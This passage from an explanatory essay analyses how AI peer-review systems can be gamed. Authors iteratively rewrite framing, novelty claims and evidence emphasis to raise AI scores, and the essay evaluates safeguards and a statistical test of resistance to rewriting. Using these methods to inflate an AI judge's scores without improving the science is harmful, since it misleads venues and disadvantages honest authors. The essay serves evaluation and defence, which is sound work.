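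Authors can exploit that luck. If they submit an unchanged paper to two such committees and keep the better result, the expected gain is about 0.4 points (0.56 × 0.7), nearly the same as the gain from the rewrite. Researchers often do this by resubmitting rejected papers elsewhere, but that takes months and requires several more reviews from other people, while the rewrite takes almost no time or work.

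Human scores also predicted later influence poorly. Among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Higher scores were associated with more citations for 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

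An AI reviewer would almost certainly be more consistent in a NeurIPS-style experiment, since many models' scores differ by only about half a point between repeated reviews. But Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. They add that if errors are unavoidable, varied errors may be preferable, because then no type of paper loses out every time.

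### Does style sway people?

Reviewers can be inconsistent without being swayed by wording, and the evidence on wording is much weaker. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) ran an experiment that resembles the AI tests. They prepared two versions of four abstracts about language and communication research, each 200 to 300 words long. One version was in standard academic English. To make the other, one person translated the text into Chinese, another translated it back, and the team corrected any changes to the science. This version was understandable but had noticeable grammatical errors. Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale.

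The non-standard versions got lower ratings, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Only 53 of the 102 respondents rated any abstracts. A mistake in the survey also meant that half of the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English, so only two of the four ever appeared in both versions. When the team analyzed only those two, the non-standard versions still got lower ratings, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.21). It was significant again (p = 0.033) in the analysis the team considers most suitable, which uses the other two abstracts as a baseline. The team calls the results "statistically inconclusive", which seems right.

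The experiment also made a different change to the text than the AI tests did. The non-native versions that Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave to AI reviewers had no grammatical errors, and the models' overall ratings hardly changed. So the results don't conflict if people mark down bad grammar and models don't mark down plain but correct English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues also didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well, so some of the lower ratings may have come from confusion.

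Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite an experiment on tone, which is closer to what AI reviewers respond to. Researchers rewrote the abstracts of ten published papers in four styles (technical, scientific, promotional and dispassionate), and 125 surgeons with reviewing experience each rated one randomly chosen version of every abstract. The technical style did best and the promotional one worst. Style accounted for 2.7% of the variance in recommendations to accept.

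Even a percentage that small may matter. Suppose an abstract in an average style has a 30% chance of acceptance. With an effect of this size, a style one standard deviation better would have a chance of about 37%, and the best and worst of four styles would typically be about 13 percentage points apart. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, asserting a paper's novelty firmly rather than cautiously made a difference of 12 percentage points to how often AI reviewers gave it at least a 6. The comparison is very rough, because the papers, styles and scales all differ. The surgeons' figure is also highly uncertain because it is based on only four styles, and the 37% could plausibly be anything from 33% to 45%. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that people are much less sensitive to style than models are.

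However, human and AI reviewers may favor different writing. The surgeons liked promotional writing least, while AI reviewers tend to reward assertive claims. If that difference is real, a rewrite that raises a model's score could annoy a human reviewer. But promotional abstracts may exaggerate more than assertive ones, and surgeons may have different tastes from computer scientists.

A direct comparison needs people and models to rate the same rewrites. Neither Macharla Vasu and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues report human ratings of their rewrites, so their experiments can't show whether rewriting would raise human reviewers' scores as much as it raises models' scores.

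### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread over reviewers with different expertise and partly cancel out when an area chair combines the reviews. They don't claim that people are unbiased, but they say AI errors are more likely to be shared, because the models learned from similar data. They cite work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and decisions as a whole can get worse even if each one looks reasonable.

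The argument can be made exact. Suppose each of k reviews has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviews have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean score's error:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

The table shows this as a multiple of σ²:

| Reviews per paper | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
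| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Averaging three reviews removes two thirds of the error variance if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only one third if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, three reviews reduce the variance about as much as one and a half independent reviews would, and adding more reviews could never reduce it more than two independent reviews would.

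A shift that affects every reviewer is even worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it. If a rewrite raises every reviewer's score by one point, the mean rises by one point, whether there are three reviewers or 30. If it raises only one of three scores by a point, the mean rises by a third of a point. In tests, rewrites tuned to one model also raised other models' scores, which suggests that AI reviewers share at least part of the shift.

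Luck with human reviewers has a large effect on a paper's score, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of paper, and more reviewers would reduce it. Rewriting is different because it exploits a weakness that AI reviewers share, which favours authors who know about it.

The value of ρ is harder to determine for real reviewers, because measuring an error requires knowing the right score. The correlation between reviewers' scores does give an upper limit, if errors are unrelated to quality. Two reviewers' errors then can't be more strongly correlated than their scores, since any agreement about real quality only adds to the correlation between scores. In Baumann and colleagues' small sample, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, so ρ for that pair is at most about 0.5. For human reviewers across ICLR 2026, the limit is 0.18. A venue that ran one model three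 times could have a higher ρ, because all three reviews would share that model's quirks.

### The hivemind effect

Baumann and colleagues have more detailed evidence about the text of reviews. AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, which they call the hivemind effect. To measure it, software turns each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scores how similar the lists are. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

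The team measured how similar reviews are within a paper and across papers. Similarity within a paper is the average over pairs of reviews of the same paper. If it is high, a second review adds little new information for the authors and the area chair. High similarity between reviews of different papers means the reviews are generic, with comments that would fit almost any submission.

They also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

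| Comparison | Human or mixed reviews | AI reviews | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, within a paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| Simulated, across papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |
| Simulated, across papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |
| Real ICLR 2026 reviews, across papers | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.29 |

For the simulated rows, the team had the two models review 60 ICLR papers and compared the results with the papers' human reviews. The last row covers all the conference's reviews, split into those Pangram labeled fully AI-generated and the rest.

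The simulated effects are very large. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 3.55 means a random pair of GPT-5.1 reviews is more alike than a random human pair more than 99% of the time. For the real reviews, a d of 0.29 means this happens about 58% of the time, and 50% would mean no difference. The real effect is statistically significant, but the AI-generated reviews alone form more than 100 million pairs, and with that many pairs even a trivial difference would be significant.

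The simulation probably exaggerates the effect because both models had the same instructions and detailed format, which Baumann and colleagues acknowledge explains part of the similarity. Phrases were also repeated far more in the simulation than in real reviews. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of real AI-generated reviews, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, hardly more than the 0.5% for the other reviews. Real reviewers use different models and write their own instructions, which seems to remove most of the repetition. But a conference that ran one official AI reviewer would be much closer to the simulation.

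Length also matters in the real data, where AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. When Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length, the effect fell to 0.14. When they left out summaries and strengths and compared only the weaknesses and questions, it rose to 0.35, so stock praise and similar summaries don't explain it. The effect also varied by research area, from 0.02 for causal reasoning to 0.45 for infrastructure and systems. Undetected AI text in the comparison group may hide part of the difference. These results suggest a real but small effect.

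The study also compares the real reviews only across papers. The argument that errors cancel depends more on how similar reviews of the same paper are, because an area chair combines those reviews. The evidence on that similarity comes entirely from the simulation.

Similar text doesn't always mean similar judgement, either, because two reviews can discuss the same experiment in the same vocabulary while one calls it convincing and the other inadequate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared individual criticisms, which gives more direct evidence, and they also found that AI reviewers overlapped far more than people did. That supports the hivemind effect, but most of the AI criticisms in the study were correct, and two reviewers who find the same real flaw aren't sharing an error.

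Baumann and colleagues see the poorer match between AI scores and acceptance decisions as a practical consequence of this sameness. But the gap in AUC shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05 among the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews (0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores). These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the smaller gap suggests that averaging several real AI reviews cancels some of their errors.

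### Do human reviewers share errors too?

Baumann and colleagues say that tactics for gaming one human reviewer don't transfer to others, but they don't test this. The claim is surely true of some tactics, such as citing a particular reviewer's work, but less obviously true of writing style. If reviewers in general mark down clumsy English, a good copy-editor raises every score, and adding more reviewers doesn't shrink that gain either.

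People do share some biases. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues describe an experiment in which science faculty rated applicants for a research job as more competent if they seemed to be men, although the applications were otherwise identical. In another, scholars in certain fields rated the same abstracts higher when the authors seemed to be men. Conferences can limit such biases by hiding authors' names, but reviewers still see the authors' English.

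*Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation* argues that linguistic bias is deeply ingrained. It describes research in which one-year-olds more readily took food from speakers of their native language, and five-year-olds preferred friends without a foreign accent. If the bias starts that early, many reviewers probably share it. But these studies looked at children's reactions to speech, which may have little to do with how an expert judges a written paper.

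The 2014 NeurIPS scores are weak evidence that reviewers on the same committee share errors. Cortes and Lawrence compare the correlation between the two committees' mean scores, 0.55, with their model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two single reviewers. For the means of three reviews, the same model implies a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, which is three standard errors above the measured value.

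One explanation is that part of the agreement within a committee came from the committee itself and not from the paper, perhaps because its members read one another's reviews. If so, ρ would be roughly 0.2. The 2021 data fit this explanation, since discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' mean scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

Human reviewers' errors are therefore probably correlated, but they still seem less so than those of AI reviewers. The difference may be shrinking, because many human reviewers now use the same few chatbots. Baumann and colleagues warn that the hivemind effect could appear even when a person remains responsible for each review, if that person defers to a model's suggestions.

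### Papers that become more alike

Shared preferences among reviewers could also make papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues tested this by comparing the abstracts and introductions of their 60 papers before and after the automatic rewrite. Average similarity between different papers rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. This increase is about as large as the typical spread between pairs (d = 1.02).

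The increase is probably real, but its precision is doubtful. The team reports 6,903 pairs, although 60 papers can form only 1,770. Each paper also belongs to many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty.

What made the papers more alike is also unclear. Baumann and colleagues describe it as convergence towards the style that AI reviewers reward. But GPT models did all the rewriting, and a model asked only to correct the English might also make texts more uniform. A control group would separate the two effects if the same models polished its papers without seeing a review or aiming for a higher score. If those papers converged just as much, the cause would be the shared writing tool, and papers would become more alike even at a conference where only people review them.

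## Which safeguards reduce the effect?

Stricter instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, but in a large experiment they only lowered the scores and didn't make AI reviewers less sensitive to wording. Averaging more reviews or more models removes noise but leaves any shift the reviews share. Scoring a paper's evidence separately from its author's framing addresses the cause more directly, but it is still mostly a proposal. The people who make the final decisions also don't seem to correct fully for AI scores.

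### Stricter instructions

Li, Wang and colleagues changed six features of the writing one at a time and tested their AI reviewers with both normal and strict instructions. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and prohibited rewarding presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. A venue trying to prevent gaming would probably write similar instructions.

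Scores fell sharply. The rewritten papers averaged 6.30 under the normal instructions and 4.93 under the strict ones, and 95% of papers scored lower. But the wording mattered as much as before. The table shows the gap between the "positive" and "negative" versions of each feature, calculated from the team's average changes:

| Feature | Gap, normal instructions | Gap, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
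| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Contribution salience | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical register | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | 0.04 | −0.02 |

None of the three large gaps shrank. The gap for evidence framing grew, mainly because emphasising the results now raised the score by 0.38 points instead of 0.20. This may be partly because scores near 5 have more room to rise than scores near 6. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude only that strictness had no consistent effect on sensitivity, which is fair because the reviewers differed.

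The strict instructions let presentation count if it changes the scientific assessment, and framing seems to change it. This may explain the result, since a reviewer that mistakes framing for merit can follow the instructions and still give the higher score. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite under the strict instructions, changes in the overall rating correlated at about 0.8 with changes in the contribution score, but at less than 0.2 with changes in the presentation score.

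The strict instructions did make the scores more realistic. Human reviewers had given the original papers an average of 4.78, while the five AI reviewers averaged 6.29 under the normal instructions and 4.92 under the strict ones. The typical gap between AI and human scores shrank for all five. A venue that checked only agreement with human scores could easily believe it had fixed its reviewer. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' study, three AI reviewers' scores had correlations of about 0.6 with average human scores on a set of 64 papers, yet rewriting raised scores from all three.

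Harsher scoring also makes little difference to a venue that accepts a fixed share of papers, because it lowers scores overall but mostly keeps the same ranking. The rankings under the two sets of instructions had a correlation of 0.86.

More detailed instructions might work better than stricter ones, but the evidence is unclear. Li and colleagues, who rewrote only abstracts, tried a longer set of instructions that asked the reviewer, among other things, whether the paper supports its claims. Fewer rewrites succeeded with these instructions, but the team had tuned the abstracts to different ones, so the mismatch alone could explain the drop.

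### More reviews of the same paper

Having the same model review a paper several times reduces reviewer noise but not a bias that appears in every review, and it can even make rewriting raise scores more reliably.

Suppose a paper would average 5.8 over a very large number of AI reviews, the acceptance threshold is 6, and a rewrite adds 0.45 points. If single reviews vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chances of acceptance are:

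| | One review | Mean of eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 13% |
| Rewrite | 69% | 92% |

The extra reviews make the original less likely to be accepted by luck, but they also make the rewrite almost certain to be accepted. They are more useful for weaker papers. If the original would average 5.0, the rewrite would average 5.45, still below the acceptance threshold, and eight reviews cut the rewrite's chance of acceptance from 14% to about 0.1%.

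Repeated reviews can also make an inflated score look more trustworthy, since a paper's ratings tend to agree more closely after a successful rewrite.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models may not help much, because the models can share weaknesses. Li, Wang and colleagues found that all five of their reviewers generally preferred the same framing of novelty, evidence and scope.

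A panel's mean score shifts by the average of its members' shifts, so the gaps in the first table show how far the score of a panel of these five models would shift. A panel protects a venue from relying entirely on the most easily swayed model. When Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and the reviewers had normal instructions, the gap for evidence framing was 1.03 points with GPT-5 mini, 0.63 for the average of the five reviewers, and 0.33 with GPT-5.5. On these figures, a venue would do better to use GPT-5.5 alone than the whole panel, although another set of papers might favour a different model.

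The five reviewers agreed more on how to rank the papers than on which papers gained from rewriting. Averaging a panel's scores may therefore reduce some of the gains specific to one paper and one model. However, most of these comparisons used one review per version, and noise in single reviews would also make the reviewers seem to disagree about which papers gained.

A panel also makes it harder for authors to tune a paper to the reviewer, especially if the venue keeps its choice of models secret. This offers only partial protection, because rewrites tuned to one model also raise other models' scores. Neither Li and colleagues nor Li, Wang and colleagues tested a panel as a defence.

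### Comparing papers with one another

An AI reviewer could read two papers and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. Many such comparisons produce a ranking. This removes the problem of generous scoring, since a model that would score every paper highly still has to choose one. Yang and colleagues similarly had their judge compare reviews in pairs because language models' absolute scores tend to drift towards the middle of the scale.

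Comparing papers in pairs doesn't remove the advantage of rewriting if only one author has done it. Suppose two papers are equally good, a rewrite is worth 0.45 points, and the model's impression of each paper varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rewritten paper would then win about 74% of comparisons instead of half. This assumes that the model forms the same impressions when it compares papers as when it scores them. Reading two papers side by side might draw its attention to differences in the evidence, or it might make the more confidently worded paper stand out more.

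The rewriting experiments described so far can't show whether comparing papers would reduce the effect, because their AI reviewers scored each paper separately. Comparisons also add a new source of error. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order of two answers could reverse a language model's preference, so a venue would have to run each comparison in both orders.

### Putting every paper into a standard style

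If authors can raise their scores by rewriting, a venue could have a language model rewrite every submission in the same neutral style before review. Ideally, two versions of a paper that differ only in wording would then come out the same and get the same score.

Vocabulary and sentence structure are the easiest features of a paper to standardise, but they had almost no effect on scores in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment. How strongly a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope did affect scores. To standardise that presentation, the model would have to judge how strong a claim the evidence supports. This judgement is already a large part of reviewing, and the paper's framing could mislead the model here too.

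It could also introduce errors, for example by strengthening a cautious claim or smoothing over a contradiction that the reviewer should have seen. Authors could reasonably object to a rejection based on text they hadn't written.

As a narrower safeguard, the venue could withhold the abstract or replace it with one that a model writes from the rest of the paper. Either option would remove the only text that Li and colleagues' method changes. The replacement abstracts might raise many scores, since the most successful kind of rewrite in that study was also a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, but every author would get the same treatment. Neither option would stop an author who rewrites the whole paper.

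Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Li, Wang and colleagues all gave their reviewers the text as the authors or rewriters wrote it. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the effect would remain if the text were standardised.

### Scoring claims and evidence

Yang and colleagues propose, but did not test, having an AI reviewer score soundness from the methods, experiments and results before judging the writing separately. A clearer paper could still earn credit for clarity, but its framing would have less influence on the scientific score.

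Having one model extract a paper's facts into a form, and another score only the form, might reduce the effect. For the two-dataset paper, the entry would have been "two datasets", and the scoring model would never have seen the phrase "complementary data regimes".

Other edits to the same paper would have been harder to stop. An extraction form would probably list the added proposition as theoretical evidence, leaving the scoring model to detect that it only restated a known result. Framing can also enter through the evidence itself, such as the captions and tables that Li, Wang and colleagues let their rewriters edit.

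A stricter design would show the reviewer only what Yang and colleagues didn't allow their system to change: data, tables, figures, equations and proofs. If the rewriter left this material unchanged, its edits could not affect the score. But a reviewer that sees only this material can't judge why the question matters or how the work differs from earlier research, so people would have to assess novelty and significance.

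Some existing work comes close to this design. Teo and colleagues used a language model to map each paper's claims, evidence, methods, implementation details and theorems, with a quotation for each item. They used the maps to plant errors and grade their severity, not to score papers, but a reviewer could score such a map. They also describe an earlier system, Generative Agent Reviewers, that turns a paper into a similar map before several simulated reviewers assess it.

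Teo and colleagues' own review system has separate agents read the main text and the appendix, and builds a detailed understanding of the paper before writing a review. The team tested it against explicit manipulation, but we can't infer from those tests how it would respond to a rewrite that keeps to the facts.

Some indirect evidence supports asking narrower questions. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhat and Varma, who reworded the instructions given to language-model judges without changing their meaning. The stability of the judgements depended more on whether the judged quality could be verified than on the size of the model. "Does the paper test more than two datasets?" should therefore get a steadier answer than "Is the evaluation convincing?" But that study varied the judges' instructions, not the text they judged. Li, Wang and colleagues also cite a study which found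 that rigid rubrics can reduce agreement with human scores, so a form with only narrow questions might miss what makes a paper good.

### Detecting rewritten papers

Searching for hidden commands doesn't catch rewriting. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help much either, because most venues allow authors to polish their papers with a language model. Suppose 600 of 1,000 authors do so, and 50 of those 600 are trying to raise an AI score. Even a perfect detector of AI editing would flag the 550 innocent authors along with the other 50, and it would miss anyone who copied the successful changes by hand.

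Li and colleagues say their rewritten abstracts are hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific editing. Their evidence is the fluency comparison with GPT-2 XL, not a test of whether people or detection software can tell the two apart, so a detector might do better than they expect.

Yang and colleagues object more fundamentally that even a perfect detector would lack a well-defined target. To tell clarification from manipulation, someone would have to compare the claims with the evidence, and a reviewer who did this well wouldn't need to know whether the author had rewritten the paper.

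### Do people correct an inflated AI review?

At most venues, a person still decides which papers to accept and could notice that an AI review is too generous. Li and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could bias area chairs and shift some recommendations from rejection towards acceptance. This is plausible, but they report no experiment in which area chairs, whether people or models, read the inflated reviews.

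The best evidence on real decisions comes from *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which covers all 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024 and their 28,028 reviews. The team used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to classify reviews as human or AI-assisted. After subtracting the detector's false-alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted.

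AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers. To find out whether this affected decisions, the team matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7.

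Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, compared with an acceptance rate of 73.6% without AI assistance. If area chairs had fully corrected for the higher scores, there should have been no difference.

These estimates are uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points for the overall effect. The team also examined seven groups, including the borderline one, which makes it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance.

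The overall effect also looks too large for the scores alone to explain. If one of four reviews is 0.14 points higher, the mean rises by only 0.035 points. For that to raise the average paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, each point of mean score would have to raise it by nearly 90 percentage points. Area chairs may also have found the text of AI-assisted reviews persuasive. But the AI-assisted reviews weren't assigned at random, so the matched papers could have differed in ways the team didn't measure.

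Russo Latona and colleagues' result suggests that extra generosity in a review can affect the decision, although they did not study rewritten papers, and some of the AI-assisted reviewers may have chosen their own scores and used a model only for the prose. Inflation from rewriting should be harder to correct than generosity toward all papers. An area chair who knows that AI reviews score too high can subtract the same amount from all of them, but to correct for a rewrite, the chair would need to know what the paper would have scored without it. Flagging AI-written reviews, as ICLR did in 2026, helps only with the general generosity.

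Area chairs can catch the problem if they read the paper and check the review's praise against the evidence, but they face the same time pressure as reviewers. Russo Latona and colleagues expect some area chairs to use AI for their own summaries and decisions. This would be riskier than one reviewer using AI, because each paper has several reviews but only one area chair summary.

An experiment could measure how well people correct inflated reviews. Researchers would give area chairs the same paper with the same human reviews, and randomly add either an ordinary AI review or one inflated by rewriting. If about half the papers would normally be accepted, roughly 400 decisions per group would usually be enough to detect a change of 10 percentage points in the acceptance rate.

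## What should be shown before AI scores count in decisions?

No safeguard that researchers have tested makes an AI reviewer's scores independent of wording, so a venue that wants to use such scores must decide how much influence from wording it can accept. Baumann and colleagues set two conditions for automating peer review. The system must keep the variety of expert opinion that several reviewers provide, and nobody should be able to easily raise its scores without improving the science.

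Yang and colleagues propose a stricter version of the second condition, under which scores shouldn't systematically rise when the presentation changes but the scientific content stays the same. An AI reviewer whose scores rose only after eight rounds of revision might meet Baumann and colleagues' condition, since eight rounds aren't trivial, but it would fail the stricter one. The stricter version seems right, because an author can run those rounds with little money and almost no work.

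### Three requirements for deployment

Baumann and colleagues also list what a venue should do before it uses AI in peer review at scale:

- Test the system against manipulation, including ordinary rewriting as well as hidden commands. If authors can trivially game it, it should not influence acceptance.
- Validate its accuracy, with an acceptable rate of false alarms.
- Publish the instructions, the model version and the way the output enters the process, so that outsiders can audit it.

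The accuracy requirement mainly concerns tools that look for errors in papers. Baumann and colleagues report false positive rates as high as 35%, which could mean either that 35% of the papers a tool flags are sound or that it flags 35% of all sound papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the tool finds 80 of them. It would wrongly flag about 43 papers under the first meaning and 315 under the second, so a venue should say which rate it means.

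None of the three requirements covers variety of opinion, although it is one of the two conditions. A venue could test for this variety by having experts count the distinct, correct criticisms in a paper's usual set of human reviews, then count again after replacing one of those reviews with an AI review.

*AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why two biomedical journals still ban reviewers from using AI. Reviewers have to keep manuscripts confidential, and an AI company could train its models on an uploaded one. Even a private system might carry a manuscript's ideas into the reviewer's own later work, and the journals can't verify which system a reviewer uses. A venue that runs the model itself knows which system it is using, but it still needs the authors' consent and a guarantee that nobody will train on their papers.

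### Tasks that a person can check

How much evidence a venue needs depends on the task. Baumann and colleagues consider AI help appropriate where people can quickly verify the result, and much less so where the task relies on human judgement. Tasks in peer review cover the whole range:

| Task | How a person can check the output |
|---|---|
| Finding formatting errors or false references | Look at the page or search for the reference, usually within a minute |
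| Suggesting changes to a reviewer's draft | The reviewer reads each suggestion and accepts or rejects it |
| Finding errors in a proof or statistical analysis | An expert follows the argument or repeats the calculation, which may take hours |
| Judging whether the experiments support a claim | Experts can give reasons, but they often disagree |
| Judging novelty and significance | No direct check, and later influence takes years to appear |

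Conferences have already tried AI on easier tasks. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on their drafts revised them. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar pilot, in which a tool flags reviews that may fall short of the guidelines. The organisers warn that a flagged review isn't necessarily at fault.

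An Overall rating combines several of these judgements, including the ones nobody can check directly. An editor can't confirm that a paper deserves a 7, though they can confirm that it lacks an important comparison.

People can also check what an AI reviewer finds more easily than what it misses. If it reports a broken step in a proof, an expert can check that step, but if it reports no errors, someone has to review the whole paper to be sure. Letting AI exempt papers from human scrutiny is therefore riskier than letting it add criticisms for people to check.

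Even easily checked tasks can change how people do research. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that when sensible habits become universal requirements, authors put more effort into signalling rigour and less into theory or exploratory work. One such habit is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. The same could happen with an AI tool that only shows human reviewers which checks a paper passed. NeurIPS tested an AI checklist assistant in 2024, and according to Baumann and colleagues, it was helpful but could be gamed.

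### A pass mark for resistance to rewriting

Suppose a venue wants to use an AI reviewer that rates papers from 1 to 10. It first has to decide how large a score shift it would tolerate from rewriting that changes only the presentation, for example 0.2 points. A language model then rewrites 400 papers, and people check that the scientific content is unchanged. The AI reviewer rates both versions of each paper, and the venue calculates the 400 score differences.

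If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their mean is 1/√400, or 0.05 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.08 points, on each side of the mean. The venue passes the system only if the whole interval lies below 0.2 points, so the observed shift has to be below about 0.12 points.

The chance of passing depends on the true shift, meaning the average the venue would find if it could test an unlimited number of papers:

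| True score shift | Chance of passing with 400 papers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 64% |
| 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.45 | Practically none |

The test uses a 90% interval, which leaves 5% beyond each end, so that a system right at the limit passes only one time in 20. However, a system with an acceptable shift of 0.10 fails more than a third of the time. With 1,600 papers, that system would pass 99% of the time.

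The standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption that the venue should replace with its own measurement. If single reviews of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, noise alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 0.7, and real differences between papers could account for the rest of the assumed 1 point. If the reviews have a standard deviation of 1.24 points, as with the noisiest model in earlier tests, noise alone gives 1.75. The venue would then need at least 1,225 papers for the same precision, or several reviews of each version.

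The tolerance of 0.2 points is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose a venue accepts 27% of papers, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If acceptance depended only on the AI score, gaining 0.2 points by rewriting while nobody else rewrote would raise a paper's average chance of acceptance from 27% to about 32%. If the AI score counted for only a quarter of the mean, the chance would rise to about 28%. A venue should choose its tolerance based on how much weight the AI score will have.

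### Why "no significant effect" is not a pass

If a venue rewrote only 20 papers and found no statistically significant shift in scores, that would not show that its system is safe. The standard error would be 0.22 points, so an observed shift of 0.3 points would not be significant. Its 90% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true shift could be more than three times the tolerance. A test of this size would miss a true shift of 0.45 points, the average gain from Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite, about half the time.

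A test on 20 papers couldn't meet the pass mark above even if the observed shift were exactly zero, because the interval would extend to nearly 0.4. The venue would need at least 68 papers. Under the usual significance test, collecting less data makes a system more likely to pass, because any effect is harder to detect in a smaller sample. The pass mark instead requires enough data to rule out a harmful shift.

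A statistically significant shift can also be acceptable. With 400 papers, an observed shift of 0.10 points is just significant at the 5% level, but the upper end of its confidence interval is about 0.18, so the system passes.

### Decisions near the threshold

A small average shift in scores can have a larger effect on decisions if it is concentrated among borderline papers, so the venue should also count how many decisions change in each direction. Suppose 40 of the 400 papers move from rejection to acceptance after rewriting, and 20 move the other way. The net gain is 20 papers, or 5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 2 to 8. A venue that tolerated a net gain of at most 3 points would fail this system, even if the average shift were small.

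A random sample may contain few papers close to the threshold, so the venue should add more of them. It should choose them by their human scores or by separate AI reviews to avoid selection bias.

### Rewriters that respond to the reviewer

The result also depends on how thorough the rewriting is. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, a single rewrite raised scores only about a quarter as much as Yang and colleagues' full system did, so a venue that tested only a single rewrite would miss most of the increase.

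A realistic test therefore needs a rewriter that reads the AI reviews, revises the paper and keeps the highest-scoring version. The final score should come from new reviews, because the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck, which would overstate the effect of rewriting. At 27 reviews per paper, as in Yang and colleagues' longest runs, 400 papers would require 10,800 reviews. AAAI's reviewing system cost less than a dollar per paper, so at that price the reviews would cost less than $11,000. A large conference can afford that plus the cost of rewriting.

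### Scores should fall when the science gets worse

An AI reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would pass all of these tests. To rule this out, the venue also needs to test it on versions of papers with damaged science, for example without the key comparison or with a broken step in a proof. The reviewer has to lower the score for these versions, not just mention the flaw.

The venue could require that a serious flaw lower the score by at least one point on average. With 400 pairs and the same standard deviation, the observed average drop would have to be about 1.08 points for the whole 90% interval to lie above one point. The venue should also rewrite the damaged versions and check that they still score clearly below the unpolished originals.

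### A pass expires

A passing result applies only to the model and instructions tested. AI companies replace their models often, and a new one may react differently to wording, so the venue should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It should also retest an unchanged system periodically, because authors will find new ways to raise scores.

Retesting needs new papers, since a newer model may have trained on the old ones. For this reason, Yang and colleagues built their collection of preprints so that they can add recent papers by rerunning the software that assembled it. They have released the collection and their rewriting system.

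Testing several sets of instructions makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If a venue tries ten sets that all have a true shift of exactly 0.2 points, and the results are independent, each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The venue should therefore test the version it chooses again on papers it hasn't used before.

### Should a venue publish its prompts?

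Baumann and colleagues argue that publishing prompts and model versions allows independent audits, helps researchers find biases, and builds trust. But an author could use the same information to copy the AI reviewer and revise a paper until the copy gave it a high score.

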